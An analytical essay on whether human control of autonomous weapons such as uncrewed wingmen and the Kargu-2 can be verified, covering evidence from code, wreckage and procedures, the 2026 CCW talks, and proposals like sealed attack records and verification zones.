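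Few armed forces would let a foreign inspector read the aircraft's code, since it would show an enemy how to defeat the aircraft. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, adds that the code may be too complex to understand, especially if machine learning produced part of it. An inspector can't read a neural network and work out which aircraft it will label hostile. This is less of a problem for establishing the operator's role, because the code that waits for consent can be a few ordinary lines even if the code that recognises targets is unreadable.

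Proving that no autonomous mode exists is much harder, and Gubrud and Altmann call it "virtually impossible". The code that bypasses consent might be a few lines among millions, and it might look like a test function. Engineers have legitimate reasons to write such functions, for instance to check the launch sequence on the ground without a pilot. An inspector would also need to confirm that the program on the aircraft came from the code they read.

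Even a perfect inspection can only show how the aircraft works on that day. As Altmann notes, the owner could quickly upload modified software afterwards. This is easy with modern drones. In February 2026, a YFQ-44A switched from one company's mission software to another's during a flight.

Gubrud and Altmann think that a secret autonomous mode would still be hard to develop, because a powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive testing and large test programmes are difficult to hide. This argument is good for a state that starts from nothing, but weaker for an air force that already flies drones whose software finds targets, ranks them and manoeuvres into firing position, then waits for a pilot's consent. Those flights openly test nearly everything an autonomous attack requires. Only attacking without waiting for consent would remain untested, and the air force could try that in simulation.

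### Hardware

A drone's hardware limits what it could have done. For example, a drone with no means of receiving commands can't have waited for permission in flight. Kallenborn considers this strong evidence that the drone operated autonomously.

The absence of a radio in a drone's wreck is strong evidence that nobody controlled the drone after launch, but it doesn't show that software chose the target. A simple attack drone can fly to coordinates that a person entered beforehand and hit whatever is there. Investigators also have to look for a fibre-optic cable, because pilots steer some attack drones in Ukraine through a cable that trails behind the drone. A wreck without a radio could therefore come from a drone that a pilot closely controlled.

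If the drone does have a receiver, this shows very little about the human's role. An uncrewed wingman needs one so that the pilot can give it tasks, even if its software picks the targets. Jamming may also have made the receiver useless during the attack.

Kallenborn argues that a specialized AI chip doesn't prove that a weapon is autonomous, but that the lack of one is strong evidence that it isn't. A drone might use such a chip to steady its video, navigate without satellites or follow a truck that the operator has selected. But the lack of a chip rules out less than Kallenborn suggests, because a weapon can find some targets without image recognition. The Israeli Harpy, for example, homes in on radar signals. A drone without an AI chip might therefore still select a radar as its target, though it probably couldn't pick out a soldier in a video image.

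Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors also examine which parts of the aircraft an AI chip controls. A chip connected only to the navigation computer can't easily fire a missile. This check would work best on simple drones. On an aircraft whose computers all share one network, the wiring may let almost any computer reach the weapons, and the software determines which ones are allowed to.

Some of the relevant hardware is in the fighter's cockpit, including the button the pilot presses to give consent. Outsiders can't tell from a drone's wreckage whether the cockpit had such a button.

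### Operating procedures

Operating procedures come closest to describing the operator's job. They specify which mode the crew should use, who may permit an attack and how much time that person has. Outsiders could not tell by looking at the Patriot launchers, for example, that the Army had trained their crews to trust the software. They learned this from the published summary of an official inquiry.

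Militaries usually keep such rules secret, and for good reason. An enemy who knew that a pilot had ten seconds to veto an attack could try to jam the link for those ten seconds. Kallenborn points out that militaries also have to fit an autonomous weapon into their doctrine, organisation and training, which produces other documents, and that foreign intelligence services may intercept orders to use it. Such evidence can help show whether a claim about a weapon is plausible. But the documents are useful only if the military is fairly open about them, and intelligence services rarely publish what they intercept.

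The crew may also depart from the procedures. When jamming blocks requests for approval, a commander who is losing drones has a strong reason to switch to a mode that needs no link. ICRC (2023) raises this concern about loitering munitions, small drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. It warns that without binding rules, forces with even a latent autonomous capability may eventually use it to gain an advantage.

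An outsider who knew what the code, the wreck and the manual showed would have a much better idea of the operator's role. If the code contains both an approval mode and an autonomous mode, the wreck has a working receiver, and the manual requires approval, then the operator most likely approved the attack. But the outsider would find the same evidence if the crew had ignored the manual that day. Only a record of the attack could settle this, and usually only the attacker has one.

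### One flight, three roles

Suppose an uncrewed jet flies 60 kilometres north and 40 kilometres east at 200 metres per second, then circles a bridge twice at a distance of three kilometres. These numbers are invented. The flight takes

60,000 ÷ 200 + 40,000 ÷ 200 + 2 × (2π × 3,000) ÷ 200 ≈ 300 + 200 + 188 = 688 seconds

or about eleven and a half minutes. At the end, the jet fires a missile at a truck on the bridge.

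To inspect a bridge, a pilot who steers the aircraft sends three orders: a heading north, a heading east and a steady right turn. A pilot who assigns tasks sends only one, such as "inspect the bridge". A pilot who only monitors sends none, because the software picks the bridge from a list loaded before take-off. An autopilot flies the turns in all three cases, so the route can be the same to within a few metres.

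Someone intercepting the radio signals may not notice a difference either. If the control station sends a short message every second to show that the link is working, it sends 688 messages during the flight, whatever the pilot does. Three, one or none of them contain an order. If the messages are encrypted and all have the same length, they look alike from outside. Consent to the missile launch would be one more order, sent in a message that looks like the others.

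| Evidence | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | The type of aircraft, its antennas and its weapons | Who or what chose the route and the target |
| Radar tracks | The route, its timing and perhaps the launch | Whether the pilot or the software ordered each turn |
| Link traffic | That the drone and the control station were in contact | The orders, if the traffic is encrypted; whether the pilot was paying attention |
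| Wreckage | Receivers and processors; a log of modes and orders if the memory survives | Without the log, which mode was on; what the pilot saw |
| Crew manuals | Which mode the crew should have used, and who could permit the launch | Whether the crew followed the manual that day |
| Source code | Which modes exist and what each one requires | Which mode was on; whether the jet carried this version |

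A surviving log is probably the most valuable item in the table, although readers may need the source code or the manual to understand it. An entry such as "mode 3" is of little use to someone who doesn't know what that mode does. Even a complete log doesn't show how good the pilot's decision was. It could record consent after 2.5 seconds, but not whether the pilot had looked at the truck.

### Fast reactions and large numbers

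Outsiders rarely have the log, the code or the manual, so Kallenborn and Altmann suggest looking for signs of autonomy in a drone's behaviour, such as how fast it reacts. Altmann thinks faster reactions are probably the strongest military reason to build autonomous weapons, and Kallenborn argues that an observer with suitable sensors might be able to measure reaction speed.

Suppose an air-defence radar switches on and a drone launches a missile at it 1.5 seconds later. A pilot who had to notice the radar, recognise it and press a button might need four seconds, plus about half a second if the link ran through a geostationary satellite. A person is therefore very unlikely to have decided to launch after the radar came on.

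But someone may have made the decision earlier. The pilot could have picked the radar site from a photograph that morning and ordered the drone to fire as soon as the radar transmitted. Or another aircraft may have spotted the crew preparing the radar, allowing the pilot to choose the target before it came on. The observer knows when the radar came on, but not when the attacker first knew about it. The measurement also has to be accurate, because with an error of three seconds, a reaction of 1.5 seconds can look the same as one of 4.5.

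A slow reaction doesn't prove human control, since programmers could hide an autonomous mode by adding a five-second delay. But the delay would remove much of the speed that made the mode attractive, so watching reaction times might discourage some cheating even if it seldom proves anything.

Large numbers of drones are another sign. If 200 drones attack at once, it is unlikely that each has its own pilot. In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell cite, one operator controlled at most 12 aircraft, so the attack would need at least

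200 ÷ 12 ≈ 17 operators

and at three drones per operator it would need 67. An observer who can't count the operators can't rule out either number. Kallenborn reports that Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones, and forces of this size may well have enough pilots. He also gives an innocent explanation that requires hardly any: the drones may be following GPS routes that people programmed before launch. This is autonomy in navigation only, which worries few supporters of arms control.

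Altmann would look for a more specific version of this sign, a swarm that splits into so many independent groups that it would need an unrealistic number of operators. If 200 drones form 40 groups that manoeuvre separately, one operator per group means 40 people who all have to see and react to the same battle. Kallenborn would also look for drones that adapt to events. Drones following a fixed GPS route could not turn to avoid a missile battery that arrived after launch.

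Drones that steer around an air-defense battery mostly show that software is flying them. The software could avoid the battery and still attack only targets that people selected. A drone that chases a moving truck also looks autonomous, but its operator may have marked the truck on a screen and let the drone follow it. The strongest sign that a drone chose its own target would be an attack on something that appeared after launch, made while jamming blocked the drone's link. To be sure of this, an observer would need to know a great deal about the jamming and the target.

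The strength of such signs as evidence also depends on how common autonomous attacks are. In a hypothetical war, 50 of 1,000 drone attacks are autonomous, and suspicious behaviour appears in 60 percent of the autonomous attacks and 20 percent of the others. Then 30 autonomous attacks and 190 human-controlled ones look suspicious, so only about one suspicious attack in seven is autonomous. The signs are therefore much better for choosing which attacks to investigate, as Altmann proposes, than for deciding whether a particular attack was autonomous.

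### What wreckage can establish

Both sides in Ukraine lose huge numbers of drones, which gives investigators plenty of wreckage. Kallenborn lists what they might recover, including flight logs, altitude data, images and video. Weapons-tracing organisations such as Conflict Armament Research also identify a drone's components and where they came from. Reverse engineering, which means studying a finished product to work out how it functions, can reveal more about the software.

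Commercial drones are easier to examine because analysts already know their components and software. Military drones may have encrypted memories, and some have self-destruct functions to prevent examination. Kallenborn therefore expects investigations to yield useful clues more than proof.

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published a list of components from the Russian V2U attack drone, including a Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a type of processor made for AI. The agency said the drone could search for and select targets by itself. The processor makes this plausible and is much better evidence than a brochure. But the same processor could also help a drone navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, and a list of components can't show which function was running on a particular flight. Ukraine also has an interest in how dangerous Russian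 drones appear.

The drones that investigators recover may be unrepresentative. A drone that hits its target usually destroys its own memory, so the best-preserved wrecks tend to come from failed attacks. If jamming brings down drones that need an operator, while drones with an autonomous mode fly on and explode, investigators will find few of the autonomous ones and underestimate how common they are.

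### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known attempt by outsiders to determine what the human does concerns the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives into its target. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) lists its weight as seven kilograms and its flight time as 30 minutes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using its camera.

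In March 2020, Libya's UN-backed government began an offensive against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. It described the autonomous weapons as "programmed to attack targets" without needing a data link to their operator. News outlets reported that a machine might have hunted people by itself for the first time.

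The Panel's wording supports less than this. The Panel lists several types of weapon, joined by "or", and doesn't specify which one attacked which convoy. "Programmed to attack" without a link describes what the drones could do, but they might have attacked while the link was working. The Panel also mentions "significant casualties", but in a sentence that seems to be about Haftar's air-defence systems. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the Panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone, as does James Vincent's article for The Verge, which Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

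At least three accounts of the attack fit the Panel's description:

- The operator picked a truck on the video screen, and the drone locked on to it and could finish the attack even if the link failed.
- The operator sent the drone to an area, and it attacked whatever its software recognised as a target.
- The drone had an autonomous mode, but the operator flew it by hand that day.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya called the Kargu-2 drone's capability "fire, forget and find". The word "find" is the best evidence that the software searched for targets, but the Panel published very little to support it. Its 548-page report contains one page of graphics on the Kargu-2 and a table that lists Turkey's delivery of the drone as an arms embargo violation, identified on 27 May 2020. To show a violation, the Panel only had to prove that the drone was in Libya, which it could do with a photograph.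 It had much less reason to establish which mode the operators used. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* says that the allegations came from people whose names the Panel kept confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much they knew about the software.

Turkey denied the claim. Ismail Demir, who headed its defence procurement agency, told reporters that the Turkish armed forces have clear rules for who gives the final order, and that a human also controls the flight to the target. But he conceded that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field". According to EurAsian Times, the chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, also denied that the drone attacks autonomously and said that an operator presses a button. Bode and Watts quote him as saying that the company's autonomous technology is "mostly used for navigation purposes". The two men seem to disagree about navigation, but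 both could be right if the operator chooses the destination and the drone finds its own way there.

Neither the denials nor the manufacturer's advertising is strong evidence. STM had advertised onboard machine-learning algorithms for use against vehicles and people, which is hard to reconcile with software that mostly navigates. But manufacturers exaggerate. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes grand marketing claims about AI as often about as credible as a malign actor's assurance that a human was in the loop.

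Experts therefore read the same paragraph differently. Kallenborn told The Verge that it "heavily implies" the use of machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought it sensible to say that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were firing in the same battle, so it is hard to attribute any casualties to the drones. UNIDIR suspects that the drones could pick out moving objects and perhaps tell people from cars, but had few of the more advanced abilities that people associate with autonomous weapons. It calls the programming a form of human control. If so, the operators may have authorised attacks in advance without approving each one.

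Part of this dispute is about what counts as an autonomous weapon. McDonald notes that some people apply the term to every loitering munition and others to none. Asking instead whether a person chose the target that the drone hit avoids this disagreement. The public evidence on Libya shows fairly well that Turkey sent Kargu-2s there and that autonomous attack was technically possible. It doesn't prove that a Kargu-2 ever selected its own target there, or that one killed anyone in doing so.

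People who watched the attack could hardly have told whether the drone was being used autonomously or manually. Kallenborn said that a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". A readable log from an intact drone might have settled the question for one flight, but no such log is public.

### Studies from open sources

Researchers can also compare many weapons instead of investigating one attack. Bode and Watts compared 24 types of loitering munition, which at least 16 countries have acquired. The accompanying *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023) draws on public material, including brochures, press releases and factsheets from manufacturers and defence ministries.

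All 24 types appear to navigate at least partly by themselves, and at least eight appear to have software that recognises targets or objects. Most manufacturers advertise that a human has to select or confirm the target, and most of the weapons reportedly let the operator call off an attack. Bode and Watts conclude that human approval is still a widely accepted principle, but that the weapons seem to have a latent ability to attack without it. They say they could not verify the claims about target recognition from public sources.

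Manufacturers' advertising often leaves the human's role unclear. Elbit, an Israeli manufacturer, calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" but says in the same sentence that it strikes "operator-designated targets". The Polish WB Group offers a "fully autonomous attack mode" for its Warmate, but only against selected targets. In both cases, the autonomy seems to begin after a person has chosen the target. The Australian company DefendTex promised that its systems would never attack without human authorisation, yet its Drone 40 is among the eight types that apparently have recognition software. Both can be true if the software proposes a target and waits for consent. The ICRC quotes the head of AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade, as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today".

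Such a catalogue is good evidence of what manufacturers want buyers to believe and reasonable evidence of what the weapons can do, but much weaker evidence of how crews use them. Bode and Watts note that it is unclear whether anyone has fielded the Harpy in an autonomous mode, although many people consider it the classic autonomous weapon. They argue more broadly that automation already seems to have reduced the quality of human control over particular attacks. This is plausible, but it depends partly on inferring how weapons are used from how they are designed.

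They had made a similar argument about air-defence weapons in a study of 28 systems, which concluded that decades of automation had gradually weakened human control over decisions to fire (summarised in Bode, 2021, *Meaning-less Human Control*). That study could also draw on several high-profile failures. After an accident such as the Patriot shootdowns, official inquiries may publish details of training and procedures that would not appear in a brochure. There have so far been few comparable inquiries into loitering munitions.

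Bode and Watts want governments to publish more about how operators control these weapons and what training they get. Outsiders already know many details of the American CCAs, including the manufacturers, the missiles and the companies competing to supply the mission software, but they know little about what the operator does. The Air Force hasn't disclosed which commands an F-22 pilot sent to a YFQ-44A in flight, or whether pilots will approve each shot.

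## Proposed ways to verify human control

A treaty on autonomous weapons could restrict what a weapon can do or how armed forces use it, and inspectors would need different evidence in each case. If the treaty bans aircraft that can attack without a pilot's consent, inspectors have to examine the aircraft before any attack, since one that has never fired a missile may already break the rule. If the treaty allows such aircraft but requires a person to decide on every attack, inspecting them on the ground proves little, and inspectors need evidence from the attack itself. Outsiders can see very little of the pilot's role, so most of the evidence has to come from the state that owns the aircraft.

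### What the Geneva talks of 2026 agreed

In 2026, a group of government experts in Geneva worked on both kinds of rule under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The group had three years to draft elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, and it adopted its final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus on 4 September.

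The group defined these weapons by what they can do. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek account, reports the definition as one or more weapons that can identify, select and strike a target without human intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said on the last day that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole defining paragraph and that a weapon's intended purpose or primary function makes no difference. The transcript is automatic and predates the adoption by some hours, so the final wording may differ in detail.

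Read literally, this covers a wingman whose software can pick and attack targets, even if its pilot has approved every shot so far and the unit's procedures require that approval. It is less clear whether this also covers a wingman that would need a software update to do so. If it does, many modern armed drones could qualify, but if it doesn't, a wingman could pass inspection and gain the ability in a later update.

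In den Bosch also distinguished a specific group of targets from a class of targets. If the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves picked out a formation, it is a "specific group of targets", which seems to keep the weapon outside the description. If they name only a class and the weapon selects targets within it, the weapon falls within the description. Under an earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a weapon can likewise still qualify when an operator sets the parameters of its targets. This is very close to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, so a wingman with advance authorisation would probably count as autonomous under both.

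The group's report also contains a rule about use. In den Bosch presented it to diplomats a week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, as a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. States read this requirement very differently, as the debate on the draft in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows:

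- Singapore objected to control throughout a weapon's operation. It said this would contradict the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.
- Israel said that people can exercise judgment through the design of the system, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it.
- The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that the law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.
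- Bangladesh worried that indirect control could become "merely remote or procedural".

Russia went further at the later meeting and wanted to leave the forms and methods of control to each state.

On Israel's reading, a mission plan and a list of settings might be enough to prove human judgment, while the ICRC's reading requires evidence about the particular attack. Inspectors can't know which records to ask for until states agree on what the records should prove.

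Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text. The final version leaves out references to the design and development of weapons, which could have supported inspections before use. It also leaves out traceability, which could have supported records of attacks.

Before the report's adoption, Turkey, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, objected to one form of inspection. Its delegate said for the record that the report should not be read as requiring states to share source code, proprietary technology or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised earlier. In den Bosch's summary of the agreed elements covers risk reduction, responsibility and accountability, but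 mentions neither inspections nor attack records.

The report then went to the CCW's review conference in November. By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules. Of these, 70 were voting members of the CCW, which is a majority, but the CCW decides by consensus. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement and that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". The conference settled on "develop". According to A News, the experts now have two years to work out an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu said that a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

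### Sealed records of attacks

Gubrud and Altmann designed their scheme to verify a treaty on the use of uncrewed weapons. An accountable person would have to select every target and decide on every attack, with exceptions for some defences against incoming missiles and shells. A treaty organisation would check compliance. Watching attacks live would reveal too much to the enemy, so each side would keep its own records and seal them to make later changes detectable. The scheme, with details Altmann added in 2024, works roughly as follows.

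1. The state registers its uncrewed weapons and installs a recorder in each weapon and each control station. This recorder is a "glass box", as opposed to a black box, because its hardware and software are public.
2. The operator and the commander use physical keys, which can hold codes for their identities. The weapon doesn't work without them.
3. When the operator orders an attack, the control station saves what was on the screen, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The state keeps this record.
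4. The station's glass box stores a hash code of the record, together with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a use of force identifier. The station sends it over the data link to the glass box on the weapon.
5. When the weapon fires, its own glass box stores the time and a hash code of the weapon's data.
6. Inspectors download the codes during regular visits, or the state sends them through a secure channel.
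7. Months later, but probably not much more than a year, the organisation asks for the original records of some attacks. It computes their hash codes again and compares them with the stored ones.

A hash code is a short code that someone calculates from a longer record. A very crude version for the time 14:03:20 would multiply each digit by its position and add up the results:

1×1 + 4×2 + 0×3 + 3×4 + 2×5 + 0×6 = 31

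If someone changes the time to 14:03:50, the sum becomes 46 and no longer matches. But changing it to 14:40:20 still gives 31, so that change would go undetected. Cryptographic hash functions produce much longer codes, often 256 bits, and their designers try to make it practically impossible to find a second record with the same code. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code, so the organisation can hold thousands of codes without learning what happened in the attacks.

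A match proves that the record hasn't changed since the glass box sealed it, but not that it was accurate to begin with. Altmann writes that researchers still need to systematically study the possibility of cheating. The two glass boxes offer some protection because their contents have to be consistent. The order must come before the shot, and the weapon must hold the identifier from the control station, which shows that the two were in contact. The clocks also have to agree closely. If a pilot consents 0.3 seconds before the launch and the clocks differ by half a second, a genuine record can show the shot before the order.

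The organisation could choose attacks at random or because something about them looked suspicious. If a share f of all attacks breaks the rule and the organisation examines n random records, the chance of finding at least one violation is about

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 percent of records contain a violation, reviewing 20 randomly chosen records gives a 64 percent chance of finding at least one, and reviewing 50 gives a 92 percent chance. These figures assume that reviewers can recognise a violation from its record, which is often harder than sampling enough records.

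A stolen database of identifiers could show how many attacks a side carried out and when, and perhaps from which control stations, because each identifier includes a time. Gubrud and Altmann are therefore somewhat too optimistic when they say it would contain no useful intelligence. The original records are far more sensitive, since they show what the sensors can see and how crews fight. Gubrud and Altmann would let a state reveal only selected details. The glass box would then have to seal the parts of each record separately, because the organisation can't check a single code for a whole record without seeing all of it.

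Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks. This is plausible for a ground station, but in a manned-unmanned team the control station may be the cockpit of an F-22. The air force would then have to install a camera and a recorder with public software in one of its most secret aircraft, and let foreign inspectors read the recorder.

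Drones that destroy themselves in the attack would instead send their data to the control station just before impact, and the station would compute and store both hash codes. This works only if the link holds at a moment when an enemy is likely to jam it. If the data doesn't arrive, the record will have a gap that looks suspicious even if the attack was properly controlled.

### An order four minutes before the shot

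The scheme works best when a person picks a target and the weapon fires almost at once. It provides weaker evidence of human control when the attack is authorised in advance, for example when a fighter pilot orders an uncrewed wingman to attack any hostile aircraft in a marked area during the next ten minutes, and the wingman fires after four minutes.

| Time | Event | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
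| 14:00:00 | The pilot marks the area and gives the order | The pilot's display, hands and command; an identifier in the cockpit's glass box |
| 14:00:01 | The wingman receives the order and the identifier | The same identifier in the wingman's glass box |
| 14:02:50 | The wingman's radar detects an aircraft, and its software labels it hostile | Radar data in the wingman's own record |
| 14:03:10 | The aircraft appears on the pilot's display | Nothing from the cockpit, if recording stopped soon after the order |
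| 14:04:00 | The wingman launches a missile | The launch time and a hash code of the wingman's data |

The two glass boxes prove that an order left the cockpit before the launch and that the link worked at 14:00:01, but not that the link still worked at 14:04:00. Gubrud and Altmann seem to assume in their sketch that the order and the shot are close together, so that one exchange of codes covers both. In this case the glass boxes would need to exchange another code at launch. That is technically easy, because a 256-bit hash code and a 64-bit time take up only 40 bytes.

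Even with proof of a link at both times, the codes could be the same whether the pilot had selected one particular aircraft at 14:00:00 or given an order covering the whole area. The organisation would need the original records to tell which order the pilot gave. Those records would also show that the wingman first detected its target at 14:02:50, almost three minutes after the order. Unless the pilot knew of the aircraft from another source, the pilot can't have judged that target when giving the order.

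The pilot could still have judged it later, since the aircraft was on the display for 50 seconds before the launch. The pilot may have checked it against the flight plans and deliberately let the attack go ahead, or may have been looking out of the window. In either case, there is no further command to record. Cockpit recording could continue until the launch, but the video would show only the display and the pilot's idle hands.

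Whether this attack breaks the rule depends on the treaty. It clearly breaks Gubrud and Altmann's rule, because the software selected the target. Under Israel's interpretation of human judgment, the pilot may have done enough by setting the limits at 14:00:00. States could still disagree about what the records prove, even if the records are complete and authentic.

A stricter rule would make the records more useful. Gubrud and Altmann suggest that the operator might have to take one unmistakable action to select a target and another to start the attack, perhaps with a request for confirmation in between. Inspectors could then check the order of events:

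target reported < target selected < missile launched

This would rule out advance authorisation, and with it the wingman's ability to fight under jamming. It also wouldn't stop a pilot from pressing both buttons within two seconds without looking at the target. In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde asks what kind of supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgment instead of rubber-stamping the machine's recommendations. A treaty organisation might look for patterns, such as a pilot who never refuses a proposal, but it couldn't calculate how often a pilot refuses, because the scheme only seals records of attacks and a refused proposal leaves no identifier.

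Gubrud and Altmann set an even stricter standard for the commander. They require the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from non-combatants without relying on machine recognition or preprocessed data, and otherwise to hold fire. Very few long-range shots in air combat could meet this standard, because even the symbol on the pilot's display is preprocessed data.

### Inspecting only the parts that control force

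Attack records can't prove that an aircraft lacks an autonomous mode, because it may have one that has never been used. Verifying a rule about capability therefore requires inspecting the aircraft. Many experts have assumed that inspectors would need access to all of its software, since any part they skipped might contain the program that fires the weapons. In a report published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, Mittelsteadt argues that this assumption treats a drone as a single block when it consists of many subsystems.

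He proposes that states divide these subsystems into two zones. The *verification zone* is open to inspectors and includes everything directly involved in the use of force, such as the weapon release system. The *quarantine zone* stays secret and might include the operating system or fuel management. Inspectors assume that it contains AI and do not look inside.

The inspectors then trace where the weapon release system gets its instructions. If a firing command can come from a quarantine zone, they can't rule out that AI controls the weapons. If it can come only from a human source through parts they have inspected, the aircraft passes. A state can separate the zones physically by leaving out the wires between them, or with a *verification checkpoint*, Mittelsteadt's term for software that accepts only certain instructions from certain sources. On an uncrewed wingman, a checkpoint might let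 the secret mission software supply a target's coordinates but accept the command "fire" only from the pilot. This software could be short enough for an inspector to understand.

Verifying human control is harder in a manned-unmanned team because the pilot is in another aircraft. The pilot's consent arrives by radio and might pass through the wingman's secret mission computer on the way to the missile. By Mittelsteadt's rule, the inspectors would then have to assume that software could have issued the command. A digital signature might solve this problem. The cockpit would attach a code that only the pilot's key can produce, and the checkpoint would verify the code before passing on the command. The mission computer could then relay the pilot's consent but not forge it.

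The checkpoint would also need a rule about what a signed order covers. The four-minute order comes from a human and has a valid signature, so a simple checkpoint would let it through. To require a human decision on each attack, the checkpoint would have to accept only orders that name one target and expire quickly. Even this couldn't ensure that the missile goes to the aircraft the pilot intended, because the target's position still comes from the mission software. If that software has mistakenly merged two aircraft into one, a missile fired on a valid order may hit the wrong one.

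Mittelsteadt thinks it highly likely that states could not easily add such zones to current systems, whose parts are closely interconnected. He also warns that sending all commands through one point could slow the system down, and that showing outsiders the weapon controls increases the risk of cyberattack. He points out that arms control has required slow and expensive changes before. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and was still destroying its stockpile in 2021.

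Newer designs may suit the idea better. The US Air Force separates flight autonomy from mission autonomy, which suggests that dividing a combat aircraft's software into parts is practical. However, an inspector wouldn't necessarily be able to tell from the interface between the two who can fire a missile.

Because an inspection is only valid until the software changes, Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors keep a hash code of the program they approved and compare it with the program on board at the next visit. Gubrud and Altmann's attack records use the same mathematics to seal evidence of what a crew did with the software. The Air Force could still update its patrol tactics at any time, provided that the update did not change the verification zone. Between visits, a monitor on board could measure the electromagnetic radiation that the aircraft's electronics emit while running a program,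 and an unusual pattern might reveal that someone had changed the code. Mittelsteadt says both ideas need more research. An air force seems unlikely to allow a foreign monitor on a combat aircraft, particularly one that measures the aircraft's emissions.

### Data exchange and observed exercises

Other proposals are confidence-building measures that would require much less of states. Altmann models his on the now-defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe's Vienna Document. Under these agreements, states gave each other photographs of their weapon types and, for tanks and heavy combat vehicles, figures such as gun calibre and unladen weight. He suggests a similar exchange for remotely controlled uncrewed weapons, with their size added to the information shared.

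A photograph and a wingspan do not show who selects the target, so the exchange is useful mainly because inspectors learn from it which weapons exist and should therefore contain a glass box. If a drone found in wreckage or seen in a news photograph matches no declared type, its owner needs to explain why.

Altmann would also oblige states to accept base inspections and observers at exercises. He would prefer observers from an international organisation, as in the ban on chemical weapons, over states that observe each other. Observers in a control room could watch crews approve attacks and count the operators. If three operators approve 30 simulated attacks in a minute, each has an average of

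3 × 60 ÷ 30 = 6 seconds

per attack. That would say more about the quality of their judgment than any photograph of the drones. It would still only describe an exercise that the host planned for an audience, and nobody can stand behind the pilot of a single-seat fighter. Crews may also work very differently in a war.

| Method | What it could prove | What it exposes | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
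| Sealed attack records | That an order preceded a shot, that the link worked, and what the operator's screen showed | Times of attacks; later, displays, sensor data and tactics in selected cases | The state that attacks, during a war and for months afterwards |
| Verification zones | That the inspected weapon controls accepted firing commands only from a human source on that day | Weapon controls, and possible openings for cyberattack | Owners and manufacturers, probably before they design the aircraft |
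| Data exchange | Which types of weapon a state declares | Basic dimensions and appearance | All participating states |
| Observed exercises | How crews worked in front of observers | Some tactics and the pace of operations | The host, with rules on where observers may go |

Some recent work in Geneva is closer to these modest measures than to inspections. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a Brazilian paper that presents a standard from the engineering association IEEE as one component of confidence-building. UNODA's page for the 2026 session lists four workshops at which diplomats were to work through realistic uses of autonomous weapons and the legal questions they raise. A workshop that gave diplomats invented attack records, such as those of the four-minute order, would be an easy way to find out whether states can agree on what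 the records prove.

### Is human control verifiable at all?

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, wrote in a passage that Altmann quotes that "arms control of AI-enabled weapon systems is currently technically unverifiable". But it recommended looking for technical means to verify future agreements.

Altmann concedes the point about advance inspections. But he thinks a treaty that requires human control of each attack can do without them, because sealed records could later establish compliance "with an adequate degree of certainty". Mittelsteadt is more hopeful about advance inspections, at least for aircraft designed for inspection.

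How good verification has to be depends on its purpose. Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who wanted it to reveal any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Sealed records would often fail this test. If an air force secretly switches its wingmen to an autonomous mode and wins an air war in a week, proof that arrives a year later is too late for the loser to respond. Mittelsteadt counts discouraging violations as another purpose of verification, and the records may still do this because a government can't be certain that nobody will find out.

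Gubrud and Altmann likewise claim only that their measures are sufficient for a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people and nonstrategic military targets. They say that matters of strategic concern may need stronger measures. A large force of wingmen that could destroy an enemy's air defences in the first hours of a war might well count as strategic, so the scheme is probably weakest where a government has the most to gain by breaking the rule.

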